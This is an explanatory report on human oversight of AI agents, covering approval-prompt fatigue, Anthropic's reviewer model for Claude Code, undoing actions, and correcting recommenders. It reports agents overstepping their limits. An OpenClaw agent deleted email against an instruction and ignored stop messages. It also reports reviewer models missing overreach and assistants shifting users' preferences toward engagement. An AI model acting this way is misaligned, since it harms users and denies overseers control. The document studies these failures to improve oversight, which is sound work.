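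Researchers have applied the same standard to laboratory data. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a multi-task flight simulation should look at each task, given the costs. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the calculated optimum. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

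One problem with leaving the matter to Maria's good sense is that she doesn't know the assistant's error rate. She estimates it from the errors she has noticed, so each error she misses makes the assistant look more reliable. Even if she reasons sensibly, an estimate that is too low can lead her to check too little.

The other is that her calculation leaves out Dana, who makes five wasted trips instead of two. In *Inattention to Rare Events*, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2012) model people who can process only limited information, and find that they will be unprepared for improbable events. They also identify conditions under which society would be better off if people thought about such events more carefully. An assistant whose actions affect other people seems a plausible case, since those people bear some of the harm and have no say in how closely its owner checks it.

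### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

The older experiments measured whether people caught a failure, but not where their checking went wrong. *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, followed each check step by step. Thirty-six people asked a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements without failing the tests.

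Participants had a written brief for every task. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had also warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Of the 43 unresolved defects, 34 (79%) came with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of these participants had accepted the agent's work without checking it.

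| How far the check got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, bringing the total to 28. The largest loss came from checks that were too general. In 23 tasks, people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what might be wrong. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

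Activity was a poor sign of careful checking. People who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes instead of 5.8. A product team that measures engagement by counting clicks could mistake its most careful users for inattentive ones.

Asking people how sure they were didn't help either, because they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught.

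After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round, they resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before (91% of tasks, compared with 92%), but the checks worked better. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a failed test, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 cases (9%), but those cases came from only six people. Across all task orders, people caught silent defects about equally often before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%). The rapid fading is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, but the evidence is too weak to base a design on.

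In this study, four of the six functions each participant received were defective, two of them silently, so participants were supervising an agent that was usually wrong. They still missed most of the silent defects. The 39% resolution rate depends heavily on the defects chosen, since resolution ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants also said the stakes felt low.

The study doesn't test unrequested actions, because all its tasks were requested. Its participants knew that a result was coming and had a brief to compare it with, while Maria has no warning and no brief. She does have the advantage of needing no technical skill to know whether she wants to see Dana, whereas in the study beginners in Python resolved 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%.

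### Approving almost everything

Many agents ask for approval before each risky step, which at least ensures the user has a chance to check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of such prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

High approval rates are weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands were probably safe. If 97% of prompts should be approved, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

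Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second model that reviewed the same commands blocked 937 (89%).

Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with that model. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval wouldn't have harmed them. People probably do better when their own files are at risk. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had no more to lose at the start than at the end.

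In the same experiment, human reviewers would have added little as a second check on the model. The model let 116 dangerous commands through, and humans caught only 6 of them (about 5%), compared with 15% of the dangerous commands the model blocked. Having these reviewers check the commands the model allowed would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

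Users examined Claude Code's plans more closely than its requests to take single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans and 3% of the single actions. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since users may often reject a plan as they work out what they want. But users can judge the goal a plan describes, whereas they may read a shell command and understand little of it.

By June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Anthropic's February study of how people use its agents found that automatic approval became more common with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, the rate at which users interrupted Claude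 rose from 5% to about 9%.

Experienced users may be replacing step-by-step approval with more selective supervision, letting the agent work and stopping it when something looks wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, noting that these users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, includes the caveat that Claude Code asks about every action by default, so some of the shift may come from people changing the settings to what they wanted from the beginning. None of these figures measures how many of the agent's errors users caught.

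Supervising an assistant by interrupting it also requires someone to be watching. A developer with an agent running in the next window can stop it halfway through, but Maria can't interrupt her assistant because she doesn't know it has started.

### The shortcuts developers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked, and instead prepared instructions beforehand and reviewed the result afterwards. Four shortcuts made the review manageable, and an assistant's user could easily take similar ones.

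| Developer's shortcut | Equivalent for Maria | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan and assume it followed the plan | Read the reason given in the notice | The action may not match the stated reason |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | See that the booking clashes with nothing | A free hour doesn't mean she wants the meeting |
| Skim the changes and summaries | Skim the daily summary | A wrong booking looks like a right one |
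| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Trust it with a tax deadline | She relies on it most where she can judge it least |

One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed. Comparing two agents is better than asking one to check itself, though two models can make the same mistake.

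The developers did not take these shortcuts everywhere. One read and approved every line of code in a larger system because colleagues would question him about it in meetings. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Both matched their effort to the consequences, which is easier for someone who has assigned a specific task and knows its purpose.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 heavy users of agents, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' company. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants mostly delegated small tasks. The study can show that these shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how many errors people miss because of them.

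### Are agents pushing people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic about such shortcuts. They argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it, because people who approve a stream of prompts stop reading them and people who delegate a task get less practice at it. The paper builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases in which it fails.

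Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't show that it has happened. If companies treat approval as a sign of success when they train the next model, that model can learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. The notices from Maria's assistant would then get better at reassuring her, whether or not the bookings improved.

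The main reply is that people can check less often and still check well if they choose what to look at. Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can review. (Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two positions are less opposed than they look.) The 12 people interviewed before the main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* also said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Participants in the experiment did much better in the second round without checking more often.

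This reply is right about how much to check, since Maria shouldn't have to review every newsletter her assistant files, but it is less convincing about how well people choose what to check. Experience with agents had no measurable link to finding silent defects, so using these tools a lot doesn't seem to teach people where to look. Participants checked better after seeing their own results, feedback that most products don't provide.

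Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. This answer is even stronger for unrequested actions, which may happen while the user is asleep.

Their evidence for lasting harm is thinner than their evidence for inattention. Some of it comes from developers' own accounts and from early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Even without lasting harm, Maria may lose track of her week if she no longer arranges it herself, and then a wrong meeting would not stand out to her.

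### Fewer prompts about more important things

Sending tired reviewers fewer prompts saves a lot of their attention, but it doesn't by itself make them check better. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so sparing them later prompts might only keep them at that level. In Yan's experiment, a model's review nearly halved the prompts, but users blocked slightly less overreach than when they approved every action.

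Which prompts remain matters more. With the threshold used earlier, Maria should check invitations to people outside her company if more than 0.6% of them are wrong. A misfiled newsletter does so little harm that she should never check newsletters one by one.

She can still check a random sample of the filings. If she examines 60 and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the filings are wrong. This also partly solves the problem of not knowing the error rate, because a random sample can include errors she would otherwise never have noticed.

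Mitchell and colleagues recommend several designs that fit this approach. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a batch, or stop before a consequential step and offer alternatives instead of one proposal. It can also ask users to record their own view before they see its recommendation. Maria, for example, might see Dana's email with the question "What would you like to do about this?" and answer it before seeing the proposed Thursday meeting. This would reduce automation bias, but Maria would have to do much of the work she wanted to avoid, so it makes sense only for decisions that matter.

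Ten related bookings are easier to judge as a batch than one at a time, but it may be too late to reverse some of them by the time the batch is ready. Urgent or hard-to-reverse actions therefore need their own review.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

In the 1993 experiment, people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. Nobody would make an assistant worse on purpose to achieve this, but a designer can add harmless mistakes for users to find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, and prescribing a break, a change of task or retraining when they miss one. (A later section covers planted errors as a way of measuring oversight.)

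The training experiments give some reason to expect that this would work. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. They found that bad experiences with the aid had the stronger effects. But if people come to distrust only what failed, as Bahner and colleagues found with alarms, the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. Planting wrong times would teach Maria to check times, but she might still overlook a meeting she never wanted.

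It is harder to decide how often to plant errors. If alertness fades after a single correct result, occasional planted errors will do little to maintain it, and frequent ones will take attention away from real errors. Suppose 0.5% of bookings are wrong and the designer adds fake errors to another 5%. Ten of every eleven mistakes Maria could find would then be fake. An employer can ask paid reviewers to accept this, but someone who bought an assistant to save time may turn it off. Planting errors therefore suits workplaces and short introductory training better than daily private use.

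### Review by a second model

A second model doesn't get bored. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, its rate of blocking dangerous commands stayed flat however long the session was. Anthropic's description of the system shows how such a reviewer can work:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk steps through, such as reading files or editing files within the project.
2. A fast filter judges the other actions and blocks anything doubtful.
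3. If the filter objects, the model reasons about the same action more carefully and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system calls in the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to agree. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

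In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second round of reasoning reduced this to 0.4%. That low rate can make human review practical again. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreach, and the model catches 83% of those. Out of 10,000 actions, it would block about 8 that overstep and 40 harmless ones. A person reviewing only the blocked actions would check about 48 cases, one in six of them a real problem, instead of 10,000 cases with one real problem in every 1,000.

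The 83% comes from a test on which the reviewer did less well. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. The sample is small, but these cases are closer to everyday overreach than a planted, clearly dangerous command is. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

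Evidence from actual use also favours the reviewer model. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer model. But users chose their own settings and another model graded the harm, so the difference may not be entirely due to the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

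Unrequested actions are hard to review mainly because the reviewer judges consent from what the user has said. Anthropic tried a version that received only the agent's actions, and it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Nobody requested Maria's booking, so a reviewer that treats whatever an agent chooses by itself as unauthorised, as Anthropic's does by default, would block it every time. A reviewer that accepted Dana's email as a sign of consent would make the same mistake as the assistant.

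A proactive assistant acts without a request, so its reviewer needs the permission record instead. The reviewer can then check whether Maria's entry for team meetings covers an invitation to Dana, without guessing what Maria wants. The reviewer would still approve an unwanted meeting with a teammate, because the record allows such meetings and only Maria knows that she would rather not have this one.

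## Undoing an action and correcting the inference behind it

When Maria finds the meeting with Dana and decides she doesn't want it, she has to withdraw the invitation so that Dana doesn't turn up on Thursday. She also has to correct the assistant's inference that a polite email from a contact means she wants to meet, because otherwise the next polite email may lead to another invitation.

Undoing the invitation is more urgent, because Dana could buy her train ticket at any moment. Correcting the belief can wait, as long as the assistant doesn't act on it. A product can ensure this by pausing similar bookings as soon as the user cancels one.

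### What it takes to put something back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The paper also sorts actions into five classes and suggests how freely an agent may act in each.

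| Class | What recovery takes | Example for Maria | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading her calendar | Act |
| Restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Editing a private file | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further step, at a known and limited cost | Buying something the shop will take back | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or unlimited effort | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask every time |
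| Irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Giving someone her address | Never act alone |

The invitation to Dana is hard to classify in this table. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message meant for an outsider as irreversible, but if a change merely triggers a notification, they classify it by whether the change itself is reversible. They admit the line between the two is unclear. An invitation is both an event in Maria's calendar and a message to Dana, so a designer would be safer treating it as a message.

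Developers may also be too optimistic about what users can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, 67 were more pessimistic and 6 were more optimistic. Sufi wasn't an independent judge, but the lopsided disagreement is a reason to distrust a first guess that an action is easy to reverse.

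*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the reversibility of a task as a property of the available tools, which a designer can work out before the task begins. This is a useful first estimate, but whether someone can undo an action also depends on what happens after it.

### A file, a purchase, a message and an address

Restoring a saved copy to undo an agent's file edit can destroy other people's work, even though a file edit should be the easiest action to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file in which an agent had changed one paragraph and someone else had later changed another. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's change. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

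Undoing the last change can remove the wrong thing. In Git, a program developers use to track changes, stepping back one change removed a colleague's newer work from the history and left the agent's in place. An undo button should therefore reverse a particular action, after checking whether anyone has built on it.

The reversal window for a purchase has two parts. Maria can cancel the order until the shop dispatches it, and after that she can usually return the goods by some deadline. If she returns them, she gets most of her money back but loses the postage and the time. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund option doesn't by itself show that the harm is limited. If the purchase empties her account the day before the rent is due, a refund next week won't help much.

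An assistant can lengthen the first part of the window by buying later. If Maria needs printer ink by Friday and the shop delivers overnight, ordering on Wednesday evening instead of Monday gives her two more days to stop the order for free. This approach, called delayed execution, suits any action that gains nothing from an early start.

Delayed execution also works for messages. Email programs that let people "undo" sending hold the message back for a few seconds. Once it has gone, Maria can only compensate for it, for instance by sending a cancellation. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore classes a wrong notification as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi would call it irreversible. Each is right about part of the damage, because a cancellation frees Dana's Thursday, but Dana will still know that Maria seemed keen to discuss the contract. The cancellation is also a new message in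 Maria's name, so she should approve its wording before it goes out.

*POLAR* (2026) traces compensation in current agents to the saga, a database design from 1987. Each step in a long task has a matching step that offsets it, and if the task fails, the software runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. For example, if an assistant can't get a conference ticket, it could cancel the train and hotel it has already booked. But the reversal starts only when the software detects a failure. The booking with Dana succeeded at every step, so nothing would trigger it until Maria objected.

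The assistant cannot undo the disclosure of an address. Deleting the message may remove it from the recipient's screen, but the recipient may have already read or copied the address. The owner of a leaked password can make it useless by changing it, but moving house is not a reasonable remedy for a mistake over a $15 keyboard. The assistant can only limit the damage, by cancelling the visit and telling the user at once who has the address.

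An accurate undo screen would show these differences. *Task-State Governance* proposes a preview that shows the user which steps the system would restore and marks every effect it can't compensate for. Maria would see that the event will disappear, that Dana will get a cancellation, and that Dana has already read the invitation.

Few research systems offer a way to undo an action and correct the inference behind it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. The survey accepts the absence of rollback for trivial information, since a user can overwrite a wrong preference, but not for information that leads to consequential actions.

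### The OpenClaw inbox

A user can notice a wrong action immediately and still be unable to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its earlier conversation to make room, and that this lost her instruction.

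The agent began deleting email. Willison describes screenshots in which Yue asked at 6.00 p.m. what was going on and told the agent to stop in three more messages by 6.03, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she had to kill every process on the machine.

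Accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman writes that the agents deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshots excluded recent messages and anything on a list of emails to keep, so the agents probably didn't delete everything.

Yue acted within minutes, as an overseer should, but her messages failed because they reached the agent as more text to interpret. A stop button should work from a phone and trigger a separate program that cuts off the agent's access to the account. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so the product also has to list the changes the agent made.

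Afterwards the agent admitted it had violated her instruction and promised it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise does little good if it exists only in the conversation, because the agent can lose it the same way as the original instruction. Robb's instruction to Muse may have had the same weakness.

Yue had also tried to change the agent's general behaviour in advance. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. Even with her expertise and direct access to the agent's files, she thought she might have missed one.

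### Correcting a thermostat

Owners of much simpler systems have had similar trouble. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that learns a heating schedule from its owners' behaviour. Ten of them also took part in a three-week diary study. Participants liked the Nest overall but found its learning features less useful and intuitive than they had expected.

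The Nest thermostat recorded what people did but not why. Someone who turns up the heat for a visiting grandmother sends the same signal as someone who is always cold at that hour. Owners also had trouble understanding how the thermostat worked, which made it hard to know what to change. Some developed workarounds, which may keep a house warm but can also give the system more misleading behaviour to learn from.

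Yang and Newman suggested letting owners flag an exception, such as the grandmother's visit, so that the system doesn't treat it as a habit. They also wanted people to learn how the system works while using it for something else. A note on the Thursday booking would let Maria learn this way.

### Do feedback buttons work?

Recommender systems have buttons that let users correct them, and in 2022 Mozilla tested YouTube's. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* draws on data from 22,722 volunteers. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, participants installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for the control group, nothing.

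Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one video a participant had rejected and one YouTube recommended later. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* reports how many bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
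|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla points out that users could read the top two as instructions and the bottom two as opinions. Even the clearest instruction, asking YouTube not to recommend a channel, worked only partly. The channel still supplied about 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the control group.

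"Inadequate" is Mozilla's own judgment, and Mozilla was campaigning for better controls. In the control group, only about 2.3% of pairs were bad recommendations. Still, random assignment makes the comparison between buttons convincing. People also gave more than twice as much feedback when one click was enough, although the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

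Two participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that they often had to mark posts as "Not interested" several times before similar posts became much rarer.

TikTok's "Not Interested" button did better in a more recent test. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) had automated accounts watch videos on one topic, then copied their viewing history to new accounts. They could then treat accounts with the same history differently. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account that had never watched cooking videos.

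The correction didn't always last. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when such an account was shown significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting it. They found relapses in 11 runs when the accounts had rejected the topic only by skipping videos, and in 5 when they had used the button.

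A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. But a person trying to give up gambling may want the earlier "no" to hold even after watching a few betting videos. The system can't distinguish these cases using viewing behaviour alone. Real users have more varied interests and are less persistent than the automated accounts.

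*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta now runs on Instagram and Facebook that shows people some of their inferred interests in plain language and lets them add or remove entries. The system stores these edits separately from the model's inferences, and later inferences can't overrule them. Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests as accurate, a far higher share than for Facebook's old advertising lists, though Meta filters and ranks the interests before showing them.

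A product can store a user's correction and still fail to apply it everywhere. When Meta also demoted posts similar to an interest the user had rejected, that interest reappeared 11.8% less often than with the normal filter alone, so the normal filter had been missing some posts. Similarly, Maria's assistant might store "no meetings with Dana" and then add Dana to a group call.

### When silence counts as approval

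All these controls depend on users objecting. Suppose 80% of an assistant's actions are right and its users object to 40% of the wrong ones. If the system counts silence as approval, it will record an acceptance rate of

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

The assistant is wrong 20% of the time, but its data suggest 8%.

The acceptance rate can also make a worse product look better. If a redesign hides the notices and users object to only 20% of wrong actions, acceptance rises to 96%. If clearer notices raise objections to 70%, acceptance falls to 86%. A team that aims for high acceptance would therefore choose the design that hides the notices.

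The distortion is greatest for actions that users are least likely to see. If Maria objects to only 5% of wrongly archived messages, the system records 99% acceptance for archiving and will become most confident in the work she is least able to check.

Maria's silence after an action is some evidence that the action was right. It raises the probability from 80% to 0.8 / 0.92, or 87%, though only to 81% for archiving. To weigh silence correctly, the team has to know how often users object to wrong actions, which it can't learn from silence alone. It can also find the true error rate by dividing the 8% of actions that drew an objection by that rate, 0.4.

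### When the assistant changes what the user wants

An assistant that acts for Maria every day can change her wishes as well as infer them. Suppose it keeps booking Thursday meetings with former colleagues, and after three months she is used to full Thursdays and says she likes them. The assistant may have discovered this preference or created it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may raise her satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. She then ends up with an unhealthy diet and is truly satisfied with it.

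Their formal model replaces a fixed measure of what a person wants with one that can change at every step:

total score = sum over all steps *t* of (value of step *t*, judged by the person's preferences at *t*)

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first exposure scores −100 but makes him a believer who values each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that plans that far ahead scores highest by converting him.

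Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he was already a believer when developers recorded his preferences, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either risks rewarding unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

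In an earlier simulation, reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), one recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement. Another was also penalised for shifting users' preferences in ways the researchers hadn't defined as safe.

| Recommender | Score by users' preferences as they changed | Score by their initial preferences |
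|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| With the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The simulated users' reported satisfaction would favor the first recommender, although it did them no good by their original standards. The researchers designed the simulation to reward changing preferences, so it doesn't show how often real systems change them.

Some evidence from real users suggests that approval can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort people's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't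 me".

### Isn't this what good advice does?

Teachers, therapists and friends often change what people want, and we are usually grateful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preference change as a normal result of learning about the world and reflecting on what we value. If Maria finds out at these meetings that she enjoys her old colleagues' company, her later opinion is better informed than her earlier one. Habits can also change preferences, as when someone starts running with a friend out of politeness and comes to love it.

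Carroll and colleagues accept this and note that influence may be the main reason to use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. Sharma and colleagues likewise don't consider deference or changed behaviour harmful in themselves. An assistant that protected all of Maria's habits would also preserve her habit of answering work email at midnight.

This reply is a good argument against forbidding influence, but it doesn't make later satisfaction stronger evidence. People can be content after good or bad influence, so their contentment doesn't show which they had. How the change came about is more informative. When a friend advises Maria to see more people, she hears the reason and can say no before anything happens. When an assistant makes bookings she didn't request, her week changes first, and she may never consider the reason.

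Carroll and colleagues propose a strict test, which allows an assistant to influence a person only if, under every set of preferences they might come to hold, the person would prefer the result to having no assistant. Reminders about dental check-ups would probably pass. Filling Maria's Thursdays might not, and in some of their examples only doing nothing passes. A more practical approach would be to record what Maria wanted before the bookings began and show it to her later. She might see that in March she wanted two free afternoons a week and now has none. She could then decide whether she has changed her mind or drifted, though nobody has tested whether such a reminder helps.

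### Choosing a correction that fits

Maria's objection to the meeting could mean that she is busy on Thursday, that she wants to see her lawyer first, or that the assistant should never book meetings with outsiders. A cancel button doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Users of Meta's system also rejected interests for reasons that call for different corrections. Of the rejections, 41% were for things they had viewed without personal interest and 29% were for passing interests.

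| Tool | What it changes | When it fits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time correction | This action only | Maria is busy on Thursday | The same inference leads to another booking |
| Lasting correction | A rule that outranks later inferences | She never wants outsiders booked | The rule is too broad or goes out of date |
| Editable memory | A stored belief about her | The belief is false or stale | Copies survive elsewhere |
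| Confirmation | Nothing by itself | She has just made a lasting correction | She approves it without reading |

A correction should apply only once by default, because a person who cancels one meeting has given little evidence about all the others. The product can offer a lasting correction as a single-tap option beside it. A lasting correction belongs in the permission record if it limits what the assistant may do, or in the person's profile if it only describes her tastes.

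A lasting correction should stay in force when Maria's behaviour changes, but she should still be able to change her mind. If Maria herself accepts an invitation from Dana, the rule against booking Dana should stay. If she asks the assistant to book Dana, it should remind her of the rule and ask whether she wants an exception or a new rule. Alice's case is harder because she asked for future refusals in order to bind her later self. Waiting a day before lifting such a rule might respect both her earlier and later wishes.

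Editable memory takes a lot of work to use, though it looks like the most complete tool. Stored profiles can grow very long, and few people will search one for the entry that caused a booking. A link from the booking to that entry would save them the search. *Always-On Agents* also warns that deleting a memory can leave its content in summaries and in embeddings, the numerical versions of text that software uses to search by meaning. The product has to delete or rebuild those too, or the mistaken inference may return.

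A confirmation lets the user check what the system inferred from a correction. Mozilla recommended that YouTube label its controls by their effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", rather than by the opinion they express. For Maria, the confirmation could read, "I won't book meetings with people outside your company. I'll still suggest them." The system should generate this message from the stored rule, since a model can produce a convincing apology without having stored anything.

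The assistant could also test the new rule against last month's bookings and show her which ones the rule would have prevented. If the list includes a lunch she enjoyed, she can narrow the rule before it prevents another.

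## Measuring whether users still notice and correct wrong actions

A company could give Maria's assistant clear notices, a searchable log and a good undo button, and still not know whether she would catch a wrong booking, because its data would cover only the errors she reported. To learn about the errors she didn't report, the company has to know that an action was wrong before she does. The most direct way to do this is with a seeded wrong action, a harmless error that a team introduces deliberately to see whether users notice and correct it.

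### Figures that can't replace the test

Most product teams already track complaints, acceptance and satisfaction, which are much easier to collect but depend on what users have noticed. Suppose one assistant makes 100 wrong bookings and its users notice 10% of them, while another makes 20 and its users notice 50%. Both assistants could get ten complaints, even though users missed 90 of the first one's errors and ten of the second's.

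Counting silence as approval inflates acceptance rates for the same reason. Tang and colleagues add that a high rate can come from undemanding users or persuasive defaults. Satisfaction is no better a measure, because people can't be dissatisfied with something they don't know about. In Project Deal, participants rated the weaker agent's deals as highly as the stronger agent's.

Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as sure of the coding agent's work when they had missed a silent defect as when they hadn't, and seeing their results after the first round didn't measurably change this. Teams can't yet measure oversight with sensors either. In the same study, heart rate didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones. Eye movements seemed to at first, but most of the differences disappeared and one reversed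 when the researchers compared each person's successes with that person's own failures.

### The test, step by step

1. List every kind of unrequested action the assistant takes, how often it takes each one, whom it affects and how long it stays reversible. The log is a better source for this than the product's specification, because it includes actions nobody planned.
2. Estimate the real error rate. Show some users a random sample of their own past actions, with the evidence behind each, and ask which ones they would have refused. Leave these users out of the later steps.
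3. Design the planted errors. Each should resemble a real error from step 2, do no lasting harm, and conflict with something that the particular user has said they want.
4. Have a separate program insert the errors at close to the real rate, with the same notice that a correct action would get.
5. Leave users alone for several weeks, with their own accounts, their usual workload and no reminders to check.
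6. Record whether they notice each error, understand it, correct it in time and stop it from happening again.
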